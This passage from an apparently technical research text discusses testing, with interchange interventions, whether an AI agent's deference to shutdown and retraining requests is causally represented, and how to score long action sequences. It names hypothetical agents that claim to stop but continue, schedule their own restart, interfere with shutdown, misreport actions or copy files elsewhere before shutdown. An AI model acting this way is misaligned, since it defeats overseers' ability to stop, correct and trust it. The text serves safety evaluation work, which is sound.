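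If w varies between situations, interchange interventions can test it directly, because different inputs supply different values. But the claim weakens from "the model values oversight" to "the model gives a request more weight in these situations than in those". Some variation is compatible with the original claim, since a developer's request should presumably count for more than a stranger's. The researcher has to say in advance which differences are acceptable, or any pattern of deference will fit the claim.

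Requiring a single alignment may also be too strict. A network could represent shutdown requests and retraining requests in different subspaces and still weigh both against the task in the same way. A looser requirement is that values of D be interchangeable between situations. If the value of D from a shutdown request is inserted into a run about retraining, it should have the effect the algorithm predicts for a value of that size. D could then be stored in different locations, but each additional map gives the search more freedom, so the maps have to be fixed before any values are swapped between situations.

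Some failures in new situations will come from not recognising a request rather than from the agent's values. Suppose an agent that reliably stops when asked carries on after a request in unfamiliar slang. The researcher can replace S with its value from a plain request. If the agent then stops, it had failed to recognise the request, and w is intact. If it continues, the request counts for less in that situation. Geiger and colleagues point out that calling such a failure a misrepresentation means preferring the general algorithm to a more accurate one with an exception for slang. That preference is reasonable here if correcting S repairs the behaviour, because the general algorithm predicts the repair.

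### Scoring a long sequence of actions

The toy agent only stops or continues. A real agent might save its work, finish writing a file, tell the user what is incomplete and then stop, and several other sequences would be equally good. Another agent might say it is stopping but continue. IIA requires a single predicted output, so the researcher first has to map each sequence of actions to an outcome that the algorithm can predict.

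One possible translation counts an agent as having stopped if, within three actions of the request, it ceases all work on the task except saving what it has done. The theory permits this because many outputs of the network can correspond to one output of the algorithm. But a translation that records only stopping would also pass an agent that stops and schedules itself to restart. The translation should therefore also record other outcomes, such as whether the agent interferes with the shutdown and whether it reports its actions truthfully. The algorithm must include a prediction for each outcome.

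Answers also vary from run to run, so Loos and Eberle sampled 20 for every prompt and compared how often a behaviour occurred. They calculated margins of error by resampling prompts instead of individual answers, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike.

Suppose an agent stops in 12 of 20 runs without a swap and in 15 of 20 after it, while the algorithm predicts that it always stops after the swap. The definition of approximate abstraction lets the researcher choose how to measure similarity. One option is 1 minus the difference between the observed and predicted rates, which gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A more useful measure is the share of the predicted change that the swap achieved, because it accounts for the agent already stopping in 60% of runs without the swap. That share is (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 38%.

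A swap can also change the rate by damaging the agent, because a broken agent does no further work and so looks as if it has stopped. In one of Loos and Eberle's tasks, copying the full cache led to endless repetition in 17% to 41% of answers. *Test, then Route* (2026) deals with a simpler version of this problem, in which a model chooses between answers A and B. It counts a changed answer only if A and B together keep a probability of at least 0.30. A researcher could similarly require that an agent still works competently on a task nobody has asked it to stop.

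Researchers must also decide how long the swap lasts. The request stays in the agent's context, so later steps may recompute D from it and undo a single swap. Loos and Eberle found that some effects, particularly on sycophancy, were stronger when they also replaced the cache for the words of the answer. Researchers should specify whether the algorithm describes a lasting change in D, which they can test by repeating the swap at every step, or one decision, which they can test with a single swap.

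Finally, the researcher can score each step separately by fixing what the agent has done so far and comparing only its next action with the prediction. This is more precise, but small errors accumulate. If each step agrees with the prediction 98% of the time and errors are independent, all 50 steps of a sequence agree only about 36% of the time. Scoring by steps can also miss a plan whose individual actions all look harmless. An agent that copies its files to another machine before a shutdown may be saving its work, and only what happens afterwards shows whether it has accepted the shutdown request.
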